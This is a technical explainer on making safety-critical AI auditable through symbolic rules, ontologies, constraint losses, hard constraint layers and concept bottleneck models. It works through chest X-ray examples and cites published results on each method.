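# Symbolic Rules and Domain Ontologies for Auditable Explanations in Safety-Critical AI

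## What makes an explanation auditable, and what do rules and ontologies add?

A learned model is a program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. It can be accurate without containing any statement of why it produced a particular output. Older AI programs worked from symbolic knowledge, which is written in a form that people can read and a program can reason with. A neuro-symbolic system combines a learned model with symbolic knowledge. In hospitals and control rooms, the main attraction of these systems is that an outsider might be able to check the reason for an output. An explanation is auditable if a third party can retrace its steps and test them against recorded evidence and stated rules.

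Suppose a model flags a chest X-ray for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and a reviewing radiologist asks why. The radiologist has good reason to ask. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford Hospital, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false positives, depending on the network and the site. In answer, the radiologist might receive a heat map, a list of feature weights, or a chain that runs from measured findings through a rule to the diagnosis.

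### Three answers to the same question

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's score, as estimated by a method such as Grad-CAM. It is a post hoc explanation, produced afterwards for a model that was not designed to be explainable. One way to check a heat map is to see whether its hottest point lies on the abnormality. On 520 findings from Stanford, the better of two networks placed that point inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark one point. For cardiomegaly, the network reached 96.4% at the training hospital. But the heart appears in every chest image, so highlighting it does not distinguish an enlarged heart from a normal one.

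Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether flags with sensible-looking maps were more likely to be correct. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and used that number to separate right flags from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this measure scored 0.484 for the convolutional network at the training hospital, while the network's own confidence scored 0.646. In Hanoi the measure was somewhat informative, scoring 0.618 against 0.685 for confidence. But its relation to correctness was the reverse of that at the training hospital, so a warning system tuned at the first site got worse at the second.

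A better test is to hide parts of the image and see whether the answer changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, covered each of 256 patches in turn and compared the resulting changes in the model's margin with the heat map. For the base version of MedGemma, a medical model that answers questions about images in text, the correlation was −0.098, so the patches highlighted by the heat map tended to matter slightly less than the others. None of the vision-language models passed the full protocol. Two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays beat shuffled controls on every localization measure, so the failure is not universal, and a reviewer has to test the model in use. Checking whether the heat map overlaps the abnormality cannot replace this test. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026)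 points to a brain-tumour benchmark in which the parts of the image outside the tumour are enough to predict the tumour's type.

Feature weights suit a model that works from measurements, such as heart width, chest width and age. The usual tool is SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from game theory. The weight of feature i, among n features, is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

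where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest vary. Roughly, φ(i) is the average change in output from learning feature i.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small case in which this goes wrong. A model has two yes/no features and these outputs:

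| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. Feature 1 alone determines its output, because the output is 1 whenever feature 1 equals 1. The averages are v(∅) = 3/4, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 5/4 and v({1,2}) = 1. So φ(1) = ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 0, and φ(2) = ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4. Feature 1 gets a weight of zero even though it fixes the output, while feature 2 gets all the credit despite making no difference once feature 1 is known to be 1. The arithmetic is correct, but the averages measure something other than what the reviewer asked about.

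Weights can also be hard to reproduce. SHAP fills in missing features from a sample of background data, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes how a different sample can produce a different list for the same patient and model. Retraining can also change the list when features are correlated, as heart width and chest width are. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the top-ranked feature changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. A reviewer with the model, the background sample and the random seed can recompute the list. Medical knowledge is little help in checking it, though, because "heart width: 0.25" is not a medical claim that the reviewer could check against a textbook.

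The chain for the same X-ray might read as follows (a simplified illustration):

- Evidence: heart width 14.5 cm, chest width 25.0 cm, ratio 0.58, view PA (the beam enters from the back).
- Rule: if the view is PA and the ratio is above 0.5, report cardiomegaly.
- Conclusion: report cardiomegaly.

Here the radiologist can measure the film, look up the view in the file header, compare the threshold with a guideline, and confirm that the conclusion follows. If the heart is really 12.0 cm wide, the ratio drops to 0.48 and the rule no longer applies. The condition on the view matters because in an AP film, where the beam enters from the front, the heart lies farther from the detector and its shadow comes out larger. Of the Stanford films with a recorded view in the study by Chapagai and colleagues, 83.7% were AP, and a reviewer can see from the rule that it would give no verdict on them.

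The chain alone does not prove that the flag came from the ratio, because a network could have produced the flag from the pixels while a separate program assembled the chain. One attempt to address this problem is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts named properties and computes its answer from them.

### Rules, constraints and ontologies

A rule is an if-then statement like the one above, and a knowledge base is the set of rules and facts that a reasoning program uses. A constraint is a statement that an output should satisfy, for instance that no report both asserts and denies cardiomegaly. A hard constraint cannot be violated: the program blocks any output that breaks it. A soft constraint only adds a penalty during training, so that the model minimises

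total loss = prediction error + λ × violation,

with λ setting the price of a violation. After training, a soft constraint may still fail on the next film, and an auditor needs to know which kind the system uses.

An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of thing in a domain, their relations, and the axioms that hold between them. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, separate general statements about kinds from facts about individuals. Three lines are enough to show both:

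1. Cardiomegaly ⊑ HeartFinding
2. HeartFinding ⊑ ∃locatedIn.Heart
3. finding7 : Cardiomegaly

The sign ⊑ means "is a kind of", so line 1 makes every cardiomegaly a heart finding. Line 2 places every heart finding in some heart, and line 3 records a fact about one patient. A program infers from lines 1 and 3 that finding7 is a heart finding, and then from line 2 that it is located in a heart, although nobody entered that location. The program could also reject a report that puts finding7 in a lung if it had two more axioms, that each finding has only one location and that nothing is both a heart and a lung.

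Logicians call this relation entailment, meaning that the conclusion must be true whenever the stated facts and rules are true. If a premise is false, the conclusion can be false too. For example, if a network wrongly supplied line 3, the program would validly derive the location of an abnormality that doesn't exist. Confalonieri and Guizzardi note that reasoning often becomes impractical in more expressive logical languages, which is one reason many biomedical ontologies use a deliberately small language.

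Real ontologies are much longer than three lines. SNOMED CT is an international clinical terminology with several hundred thousand concepts for diseases, findings, procedures and body parts, linked by formal definitions. RadLex, from the Radiological Society of North America, covers imaging vocabulary, including the words radiologists use for what they see on a film. For power grids, the Common Information Model is a family of international standards that describes equipment such as lines, transformers and breakers and how they connect. It is meant for exchanging data between utilities' software, so engineers usually have to add rules before a program can use it to reason about safe operation.

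### Faithful, plausible, correct, auditable

People often use these four words as if they meant roughly the same thing. Each can hold while another fails.

| Property | What it requires | A case that has it | What the case lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The explanation reports what determined the output | A network flags films that carry a portable machine's corner label, and its heat map lights up the label | Plausibility: no clinician would accept the reason |
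| Plausible | The explanation convinces a human reader | A text generator trained on radiologists' wording writes a fluent reason for every flag | Faithfulness: the text has no tie to the network's computation |
| Correct | What the explanation states about the patient is true | "The heart is enlarged", true of this patient, with no measurement or rule on record | Auditability: there are no steps to retrace |
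| Auditable | A third party can retrace and test the steps | A log gives the ratio, the rule and "view: PA" for a film that was in fact AP | Correctness: the check exposes a false premise |

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, since a judge or doctor will act on it as though it described the model. They argue that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not measure it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected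 the model's reasoning.

Measuring faithfulness is an unsolved problem. Researchers use stand-ins such as the hiding test, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation simpler than the model to be perfectly faithful, and they prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is and on which inputs.

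Auditability instead requires material that someone can check. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) treats an explanation as a hypothesis together with evidence that can verify it. This fits the X-ray chain well, because a patient can follow the sentence about the enlarged heart and a radiologist can check the measurements behind it. *Auditable Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that take actions, lists five things an auditor must establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. If a required field is absent, the verdict is undecidable. The view is a required field in the X-ray case, because without it nobody can tell whether the rule applied.

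### From MYCIN to the 2026 survey

Programs have explained themselves by showing their rules for about fifty years. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, diagnosed infections and suggested treatments from rules that specialists had supplied. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020), it could answer "why" with the facts and the task behind a step, and "how" with the trace of rules that led to a conclusion. Making these explanations faithful took almost no extra work, because the program ran on the same rules it showed. A successor, NEOMYCIN, added the strategy behind the order of the steps so that it could teach students, though the detail could overwhelm them. But people had to write and maintain every rule, and large rule bases proved hard to scale. Such rules also gave no practical way to turn raw pixels into a measurement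 such as "heart width 14.5 cm", which learned models now do well.

Neuro-symbolic systems use a neural network for perception and try to keep a trace of the reasoning. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023) make the usual argument for them, that explicit links between what a network perceives and stated knowledge leave an audit trail. They do not claim this benefit for every design. Compressing knowledge into vectors for a network to use removes its explicit meaning, and they rate designs that do this low on explainability to users.

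Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, offer the most systematic framework so far. They searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar for work from 2020 to 2026, retrieved 195 records, had 191 left after removing duplicates, and judged 150 eligible. They assess designs on three capabilities. Verification means proving that a property holds for all possible inputs, for example that the system never reports cardiomegaly from an AP film. Traceability means reconstructing the chain that led to a decision. Correction means fixing an error without full retraining, as when a hospital edits the threshold in a rule. Their ratings are judgements and not measurements:

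| Design | Verification | Traceability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network predicts concepts, a symbolic stage decides | Low | High | High |
| Logic enters as a penalty in training | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Network supplies facts to a logic program | Medium | High | Medium |
| Symbolic solver decides, network guides its search | High | High | Low |
| Language model draws on a graph of stored facts | Low | High | High |

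Guo and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that neuro-symbolic design is a "structural necessity" for auditing. They included only neuro-symbolic studies, so the 150 papers can show what such designs do but not that the alternatives fail. No row of their table scores high on all three capabilities, although they judge that work on autonomous vehicles and robots does as a field.

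There are also counterexamples for each capability. For verification, the survey itself cites Reluplex, Marabou and Beta-CROWN, tools that prove properties of plain neural networks. Its objection is that they scale poorly, which is a serious problem for large language models but less so for a small controller. For traceability, Létoffé and colleagues describe explanations with a logical guarantee for ordinary learned models. Each explanation is a smallest set of features that, once fixed, forces the prediction whatever the other features do. In the four-row example above, that set is {feature 1}, which is correct. For correction, one network's sensitivity to cardiomegaly fell from 0.409 at the training hospital to 0.136 at Stanford, but it still ranked the films well. Resetting one cut-off for the new site could recover many of the missed cases without retraining or adding a rule about hearts.

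If a network plus a verifier counts as neuro-symbolic because solvers and logical guarantees are themselves symbolic, then the claim that auditable AI must be neuro-symbolic is nearly true by definition, and it no longer tells an engineer to put rules inside the model. Audits can also work from outside the model. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be independently evaluated against set standards, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. Its example is an audit by the news organisation ProPublica, which found racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. That audit showed a pattern across many defendants but could not explain any single score. The narrower, defensible claim is that checking one decision in the terms of medicine or grid operation requires someone to have written those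 terms and rules down somewhere, and that writing them into the design is often the most direct way.

Even then, the trace may be misleading. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a "Faithfulness Problem", in which a system reaches correct answers by a shortcut while its log shows the intended reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model inherently interpretable is a claim that has to be tested, and this applies here too.

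### Where a person enters the loop

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who takes part in most decisions, from a human on the loop, who supervises and steps in when something fails. Written rules and named concepts give either person something specific to act on at four points.

Experts write the rules. In the X-ray case, a radiologist chooses the 0.5 threshold and adds the condition on the view. This work held back MYCIN, and mistakes in the rules spread furthest, because one bad threshold affects every film.

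Someone checks the evidence for each case by measuring the heart again or opening the file header. This takes time and only works if the system stored the measurement with the image.

A user can also correct a concept, for example by changing 14.5 cm to 12.0 cm, and the system then recomputes its answer. Researchers call this an intervention. It corrects only that case and does not change the network, so the same error may recur with the next patient unless someone collects the corrections and retrains the network.

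Last, a person approves the action, as when a doctor orders the follow-up scan or a grid operator agrees to open a breaker. Approval is the easiest role to add to an existing system, but it is also the one that most easily becomes a formality. If the person accepts wrong outputs along with right ones, which researchers call over-reliance, the approval step catches no errors.

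## How can rules constrain a model while it learns or predicts?

Soft constraints act on a neural network through its training loss, while hard constraints act through its output layer or a program that runs after it.

To compare them, suppose a network reads a chest X-ray and assigns a probability of 0.8 to pneumonia and 0.3 to lung opacity (an area that looks whiter than normal lung). The rule is that pneumonia implies lung opacity. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system would report pneumonia without opacity, which breaks the rule.

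Someone has to decide whether to include this rule, and experts organise the findings differently. *Clinically-Grounded Hierarchical Classification for Consistent Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Moon, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists pneumonia and lung opacity side by side under regions of the body, so its hierarchy doesn't contain the rule. *Clinically-Inspired Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification of Chest X-rays with a Penalty-Based Loss Function* (2025) puts pneumonia under a parent called "Fluid Accumulation", along with pleural effusion, edema and consolidation.

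### Semantic loss

Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's outputs satisfy the rule. It treats the outputs as independent, so the example has four possible combinations:

| Pneumonia | Opacity | Probability | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | Holds |
| Yes | No | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | Broken |
| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | Holds |
| No | No | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | Holds |

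The rule holds with probability 0.24 + 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.44, or more quickly 1 − 0.8 × 0.7. The loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. It would be 0 if the rule were certain to hold, and it grows without limit as a violation becomes certain. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, give the general form, up to a constant factor:

L(α, p) = −ln Σ [ Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pⱼ) ],

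where the sum runs over every combination that satisfies the rule α, i runs over the outputs that are "yes" in that combination, and j over those that are "no".

Training adds λ times this loss to the prediction error. In the example, a small increase in the opacity score lowers the loss by 0.8/0.44 = 1.82 times that increase, and a small decrease in the pneumonia score lowers it by 0.7/0.44 = 1.59 times that decrease. The loss therefore pushes the opacity score up slightly harder than it pushes the pneumonia score down. Because the loss depends only on which combinations the rule allows, rewording the rule as "no film shows pneumonia without opacity" leaves the loss unchanged.

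Listing the combinations soon becomes impractical because each extra output doubles their number. Fourteen findings give 16,384 combinations. Xu and colleagues instead compile the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications, so computing the loss and its gradient takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Some rules are hard to compile, though, and their circuits can be very large.

The original experiments suggest that the method helps when labels are scarce or the output has a complicated structure. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the rule was that each image shows exactly one digit. With only 100 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, accuracy rose from 78.46% to 98.38%. Most of that gain did not need logic, since a simpler term that rewards confident predictions reached 96.27%. With every image labelled, accuracy rose only from 99.34% to 99.36%. The rule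 mattered more in a task of finding the shortest path through a small grid. The share of outputs that formed a valid path rose from 6.99% to 69.89%, which still left about three in ten invalid. The share of completely correct paths rose from 5.62% to 28.51%, but accuracy on individual grid edges fell from 85.91% to 83.14%.

Recent results in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) fit this pattern. Language models wrote the formulas used in the semantic loss. For correct formulas, the mean change in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, was between −0.00 and +0.02. On sudoku, where the rules exclude nearly every way of filling the grid, the gain was 0.11 to 0.15. One formula, written by the small model qwen3-8b for a visual logic task, lowered the consistency of the outputs by 0.23.

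A model can have a low semantic loss and still break rules often, so an auditor has to count violations in the final reports. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that the loss is calculated from probabilities, whereas users see yes-or-no predictions, and proposes a separate score for rule violations that treats hard and soft rules differently. The mismatch is easy to reproduce with a cut-off of 0.5 and the rule that pneumonia implies opacity. If pneumonia scores 0.51 and opacity 0.49, the report breaks the rule with a loss of −ln(1 − 0.51 × 0.51) = 0.30. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 produce a report that obeys the rule, but the loss is higher, at −ln(1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.45.

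### Fuzzy logic and the choice of operator

In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "this film shows pneumonia" can be 0.8 true, where 0.8 is a degree of truth and not a probability. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework in which neural networks supply these degrees and arithmetic operators replace the logical words. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a implies b" becomes 1 − a + ab. Training then pushes the truth of the rules towards 1.

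For the example, the implication is 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, the same number as before. The two methods give different results when an output occurs twice in a rule. "Pneumonia implies pneumonia" cannot be false, so its semantic loss is zero. But the fuzzy formula gives 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84, so training would adjust the model to raise the score of a statement that is already certain.

A rule usually covers all films, so the framework also needs a number for "for all". Given truth values a₁ to aₙ for n films, it uses

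1 − [ (1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ ]^(1/p),

where p is at least 1 and sets the strictness. Suppose the rule is 0.44 true on one film, 0.9 on a second and 1 on a third. With p = 1 the result is the plain average, 0.78. With p = 2 it is 0.67, with p = 10 it is 0.50, and as p grows it approaches the worst film's 0.44. Engineers still use these formulas. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies them to business processes such as loan applications.

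Fuzzy logic has several operators for "implies". They agree when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but their slopes differ in between, and training follows the slopes. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, compared them on MNIST with 1% of the images labelled. Their rules included "if two images show the same digit and one is a zero, so is the other". Without rules, accuracy was 95.0%. The table gives each operator's values for the X-ray example, with a for pneumonia and c for opacity, and its accuracy on the digits:

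| Operator | "a implies c" | Truth | Push to raise opacity | Push to lower pneumonia | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 96.9% |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + c) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 97.0% |
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 96.1% |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 0.38 | 1.25 | 0.47 | 94.0% |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 90.6% |

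The same rule on the same data can raise accuracy by two points or lower it by more than four, depending on which fuzzy implication is used. Gödel does worst because it can only raise the conclusion. Kleene-Dienes does the same when the premise is 0.8 and the conclusion is 0.3, but at other values it lowers the premise. Lowering the premise is usually the right correction, since any given image is probably not a zero. Łukasiewicz always pushes both sides equally, but only 3% of its push on conclusions was in the right direction, compared with 97% on premises.

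Most chest films show no pneumonia, so the same imbalance would probably appear in chest film data. Even if lowering the pneumonia score is right more often than not across all films, it is wrong for a patient who has pneumonia. Code reviewers can also easily overlook the choice of operator.

The product operators remain a sensible default. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) found that they generally performed best among the fuzzy options. The Gödel and Łukasiewicz operators had slopes that drop to zero, although this mattered much less when the logic was only one term in the loss. However, in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), van Krieken and colleagues got their largest improvements from combinations of operators that do not obey the usual laws of logic. An auditor who reads "implies" in the rule file therefore needs to know which formula the training code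 used for it.

### Penalties on real data

Moon and colleagues provide the closest test to the X-ray example. Their hierarchy has 9 regions, 17 sub-regions and 28 findings, and no finding should score higher than the place where it lies. For each pair the penalty is child × (1 − parent). With 0.8 for the child and 0.3 for the parent this is 0.56, which is one minus the Reichenbach value. They trained on 213,361 studies and tested on 3,403 images:

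| Terms added to the loss | Consistent scores | Consistent after a 0.5 cut-off | Accuracy on findings | AUC on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.89% | 91.96% | 91.95% | 0.791 |
| Hierarchy penalty | 78.72% | 97.57% | 90.40% | 0.837 |
| Matching of score distributions | 65.26% | 91.88% | 92.10% | 0.848 |
| Both, with small weights | 74.26% | 94.96% | 91.83% | 0.848 |

AUC is the chance that the model ranks a film with the finding above one without it. The penalty alone removed about 70% of the violations a user would see and improved the ranking of films, but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The matching term produced the best ranking but barely changed consistency. The published system, shown in the last row, gives up some consistency to recover accuracy, and no version reached 100% consistency.

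The penalty formula may explain part of the lost accuracy. As printed, it adds a term for every place where a finding can occur. A pneumonia in the right lung is therefore penalized for each left-lung label with a low score, even though the anatomical rule only requires the finding to be in one of those places. The easiest way to reduce this penalty is to lower the finding's score.

Rules can also protect a model from bad data. *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) trained a model to continue logs of events, using training data that had been partly corrupted. As the noise increased, the outputs satisfied the rules less often without a logic loss, but adding one kept satisfaction close to perfect over a wide range of weights. A heavy logic weight could, however, make the outputs less similar to the original data. On a log of sepsis cases with 10% noise, similarity was 73.9%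 without the logic loss and 52.2% with the heaviest weight. With 40% noise, a light weight raised similarity from 68.1% to 73.8%.

### Building the rule into the output layer

A hard constraint removes the remaining violations by changing the outputs. The standard method for hierarchies comes from Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, and *GHiML* (2026), which classifies images of the sea floor, still describes it as the predominant framework. The last layer replaces each parent's score with the maximum over its own score and those of all its subclasses:

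output(parent) = max over the parent and its subclasses of the raw score.

In the example, pneumonia stays at 0.8 and opacity rises to max(0.3, 0.8) = 0.8. The parent can never score below the child, so the rule holds on every film for any cut-off applied to both findings.

Adding a maximum layer to a network creates a problem in training. For example, a film may show an opacity but no pneumonia, while the network's raw scores are 0.1 for opacity and 0.3 for pneumonia. The layer raises the opacity score to 0.3, taken from the pneumonia output. Training with the ordinary loss then increases the opacity score by raising the pneumonia score, even though the film shows no pneumonia, and leaves the raw opacity score unchanged. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz changed the loss so that a subclass's score counts toward its parent's score only when the subclass is present. Training then lowers the pneumonia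 score and raises the raw opacity score.

Their network beat the earlier systems on 17 of 20 datasets, most of them about gene functions. They also compared it, on eight gene datasets, with a network that learned without the rule and had its outputs corrected afterwards. The full method did better on all eight. On one, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.285, compared with 0.262 for the corrected network. So part of the benefit comes from training the network with the layer in place.

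Taking the maximum is only one way to satisfy the rule. Lowering the probability of pneumonia to 0.3 would satisfy it equally well, as would deleting the forbidden row from the table of four combinations and rescaling the other three to add up to 1.

| Correction | Pneumonia | Opacity | Report at a 0.5 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the parent | 0.80 | 0.80 | Both |
| Lower the child | 0.30 | 0.30 | Neither |
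| Delete the forbidden combination | 0.55 | 0.68 | Both |

All three obey the rule, yet one patient is diagnosed with pneumonia and another with the same film is not. The rule doesn't indicate which prediction was wrong. Picking the smallest correction doesn't settle this either, because raising the opacity score and lowering the pneumonia score are both changes of 0.5. *Integrating and Reasoning with Data-Induced Information* (Papi, 2026) studies separately trained classifiers that share an ontology, where one can label a patient pregnant while another labels the same patient male. Papi's framework discards such a case instead of choosing between the labels. In a hospital, the equivalent would be to send the film to a radiologist with both scores visible.

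That only works if the contradiction is still visible. Hamilton and Ali (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, recommend using written constraints as tests, because violations help engineers find concrete bugs. A maximum layer hides these violations, so a team that uses one should run the same tests on the raw scores, before the layer changes them.

### Guarantees, costs and exceptions

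| | Soft constraint | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None on a new case | The rule holds on every case, if the code is right |
| Computing cost | Paid in training; low for fuzzy logic, sometimes very high for semantic loss | Negligible for a maximum; possibly high for numerical rules, and paid again at each prediction |
| A true exception | The data can outweigh the rule | The output must be wrong |

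Guaranteeing that a model's outputs follow the rules is easiest for simple hierarchies. Numerical rules, such as the physical limits of a power grid, need more complex methods. In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a trainable layer that guarantees the outputs satisfy any number of affine constraints, which bound weighted sums of the outputs. For curved constraints, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, correct the output in repeated small steps. Under certain regularity conditions, these steps bring the output as close to the permitted region as the user asks. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) reports that, as problems grow, these steps can come to take more time than the rest of the network.

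A mathematical guarantee also depends on the software that implements it. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) reran a published constraint layer designed so that its outputs always satisfy the rules. The researchers had to fix a bug in how the code combined inequalities before the outputs were 100% valid. They also had to use more precise arithmetic and a larger safety margin, because the default margin was so small that rounding erased it and 0% of outputs passed the check. Auditors of a hard constraint should test the outputs as well as read the proof.

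The two families differ most in how they handle exceptions. Pneumonia doesn't always show on a film, particularly early on. If a hospital takes its pneumonia labels from the final diagnosis, some films will correctly be labeled both "pneumonia" and "no opacity". Any layer that keeps the opacity score at least as high as the pneumonia score forces the system to get one of those labels wrong.

With semantic loss, the effect depends on the weight λ. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the exceptional combination. On that film, the prediction error is −ln q and the semantic loss is −ln(1 − q), so the total is −ln q − λ ln(1 − q). This is smallest at q = 1/(1 + λ), which gives the true answer a probability of 91% when λ = 0.1, 50% when λ = 1, and only 10% when λ = 9. A heavily weighted soft constraint can therefore suppress exceptions almost as firmly as a hard one, but it does not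 guarantee that predictions satisfy the rule.

Developers can allow for exceptions in several ways. In Logic Tensor Networks, a low strictness p lets a few films break the rule with little penalty. *NASP-T* (2025), a classifier for aviation safety reports, gives each rule its own weight, such as 0.85 for "engine failure implies emergency landing". It penalises only the amount by which the premise's score exceeds the conclusion's. In the X-ray example, that would be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, or 0.425 with a weight of 0.85. When the system records the relevant fact, it is better to write the exception into the rule, as with the view condition in the cardiomegaly rule.

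A model can sometimes learn a rule from data without being given it. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, generated artificial tasks in which every training example satisfied a known constraint. On tasks with yes-or-no outputs, the most accurate model predicted the outputs one after another without access to the constraint, and it almost never violated it. Among methods that enforced constraints at prediction time, an exact solver that found the nearest valid output beat approximate correction layers. Real hospital labels are less clean than these, and a safety rule may not tolerate even rare violations. But the result weakens the case for adding rules purely to gain accuracy when clean data are plentiful. The stronger reasons for adding rules are scarce labels, noisy data, complicated outputs, and requirements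 that must hold every time.

### Why a satisfied rule is not yet a reason

Anyone with the reports can check whether every report of pneumonia also lists an opacity, without access to the network. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this check concerns verification, and a proof that the layer works extends it to all films. It does not establish traceability, because a network can satisfy the rule on every film by never reporting pneumonia, or by reporting both findings whenever it sees a portable machine's label.

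With the maximum layer, the computation can run in the opposite direction to the medical reasoning. A radiologist infers pneumonia from an opacity, but in the example the opacity score is 0.8 only because the pneumonia score is 0.8. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz call this delegation, and in one of their artificial tests the network delegated the parent's prediction to the child for every point in the child class. If the system explained its output as "pneumonia, because there is an opacity", the explanation would be consistent with the rule but wrong about how the network computed the scores.

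A soft constraint is even harder to trace, because training spreads its influence across the network's weights. The opacity output may also track something other than opacity, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. An outsider can check whether an output satisfies a constraint, but explaining the output requires knowing how the model reached it.

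## How can a prediction be routed through named concepts and explicit rules?

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the older idea behind the concept bottleneck model for modern neural networks. Their model applies two functions in turn:

c = g(x), y = f(c).

The encoder g turns an image x into concept scores, such as one for spiculation (spikes radiating from the edge of a lung nodule). The predictor f turns the scores into the answer y. The image can affect the answer only through the scores, so the computation runs from findings to diagnosis, as a radiologist's reasoning does. If f is a weighted sum, a reader can also see how much each concept contributed.

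### Three ways to train the model

Each training case needs an image, an answer and a label for every concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them.

- Independent training fits g to the experts' concept labels and fits f separately to the same labels. The predictor learns from correct concepts, although in use it will receive imperfect scores.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces, so f can allow for g's habitual errors.
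- Joint training fits both at once by minimising answer error + λ × concept error. The encoder can then bend a concept if that improves the answer. With a very small λ, the result is close to an ordinary network with concept names attached.

They tested these on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 visual attributes. The knee error is the root mean square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

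| Training | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Same network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays, and a sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. The knee task probably favours the bottleneck, because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On bird images, the best bottleneck model had an error rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's.

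### Correcting a concept

Suppose a predictor for lung nodules uses three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1: spiculation, lobulation (rounded bulges in the outline) and benign-looking calcification. The weights here are invented:

total = −2 + 3 × spiculation + 1.5 × lobulation − 3 × calcification,

probability of malignancy = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)).

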